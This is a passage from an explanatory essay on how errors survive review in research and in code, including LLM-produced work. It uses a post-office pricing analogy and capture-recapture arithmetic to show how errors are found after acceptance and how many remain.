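Even journal editors can miss such errors in their own work. In May 2026, the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial by its two editors and deputy editor. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references named the wrong journal or authors, or pointed to articles that did not exist. The publisher retracted the editorial on 12 November, after the editors' explanations failed to resolve the publisher's concerns. A false reference suggests that nobody checked it before publication, though the paper's main claim may still be right.

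AI agents can also act on an error before anyone sees it. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that in 152 of 695 documented incidents involving AI agents, or 22%, an error went unnoticed until it had affected people or later actions. A person was involved at each step in 114 of the 152, and the agent was working more independently in the other 38. One of the 152 involved a Deloitte report for an Australian government department, which cost A$440,000 and contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. Another was the inverted access check in a Lovable application.

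These numbers come from incidents that became public, and Wang and colleagues warn that they don't show how common such failures are. The count includes only errors that somebody found, and it doesn't measure how long they lasted.

Much of the code that models have written is too new for anyone to know whether it contains faults that take years to find. With the numbers from the post office, the chance that anyone discovers the fault within two years is only about 31%. A two-year-old program with no known faults may therefore still have several such faults.

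### Finding errors after acceptance

The post office can find the fault much sooner without reading the program. Suppose the clerks have time to check five prices a day against the official list. If they choose five of that day's parcels at random, the share of wrong prices that somebody notices rises from 5% to about 10%, and the average time to find the fault falls from five and a half years to a little under three.

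The clerks would do much better to enter invented parcels that are unusual, such as ones at the limit of each weight band addressed to remote places. If one in 100 of these triggers the fault, five checks a day will find it in 20 days on average. The clerks would still need random checks to measure how often ordinary prices are wrong.

The post office can also check prices after each sale if the delivery company later sends a bill listing the correct charge for every parcel. A computer can compare each charge with the price the customer paid. This would catch almost every wrong price, so discovery would take about 100 days. Comparing only monthly totals would be much less useful, since nobody would notice one £2 underpayment among 3,000 parcels. Even the parcel-by-parcel comparison would fail if the delivery company used the same faulty program.

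Once the clerks find the fault, they need to know what else it affected. The website may use the same formula, and the manager may have set next year's budget from the same prices. With a short list of everything that uses the program's results, they would know where to look. In research, such lists are often missing or ignored. Times Higher Education (2026) reports that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, and others have identified more than 1.1 million papers that cite about 12,000 withdrawn studies. Some of these papers may mention a withdrawn study only in passing, so it helps to record whether a result depends on an earlier one or merely refers to it.

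Repairing past results also requires the original data and code. Nichols and his co-authors doubted that anyone could redo the problematic fMRI analyses, because researchers had archived and shared so little data. Jeffrey did not have the source code of the program that reversed Chang's measurements, and some of the published structures gave only part of the atoms' positions. By contrast, Eklund and colleagues wrote that they could identify the bug in AFNI only because its code was public.

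When an LLM has produced the work, the user should keep the prompt, the model's name and version, the data, the code, the output and a log of the checks. The prompt alone isn't enough, because the model may answer differently next time and the company may later withdraw the model. The log should record what each check covered, so that a later reviewer can start with what nobody has examined.

Accepted work is also worth checking again when better tools appear. Epoch's review found faults that the original vetting of FrontierMath had missed, and a user could similarly ask a newer model to look for errors in last year's most important program or analysis. A person then has to confirm each reported error before anyone changes the work. Another good time to check is when the work is put to a new use or has to handle much more data, as binary search did.

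### Estimating how many errors remain

Two independent reviews can help to estimate how many errors neither reviewer found. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. If the first reviewer finds a errors, the second finds b, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

a × b / m

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in the postage program and another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, so they seem to catch about half of all errors. If so, their 10 errors are about half of the total, which would be about 20. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain.

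Small numbers make this estimate rough:

| Errors on both lists | Different errors found | Estimated total | Estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 12 |

Before using the formula, someone has to remove false alarms and decide which reports describe the same error. Two reviewers may describe one error so differently that it looks like two, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

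The formula also assumes, often wrongly, that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first reviewer found than any other error. Suppose the program has another 15 errors that neither reviewer can recognise. The two lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 4 remaining errors, but the true number would be about 19. Reviews by similar language models are especially likely to have this problem.

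The opposite problem occurs if the reviewers divide the work, with one reading the first half of the program and the other reading the second. Their lists then can't overlap, and the formula gives no answer. Both should review the whole program without seeing each other's results. Ideally, they also use different methods. For example, a clerk could compare prices with the official list while a model reads the code. Even then, the estimate is best treated as a minimum, because some errors will be hard for both to see.
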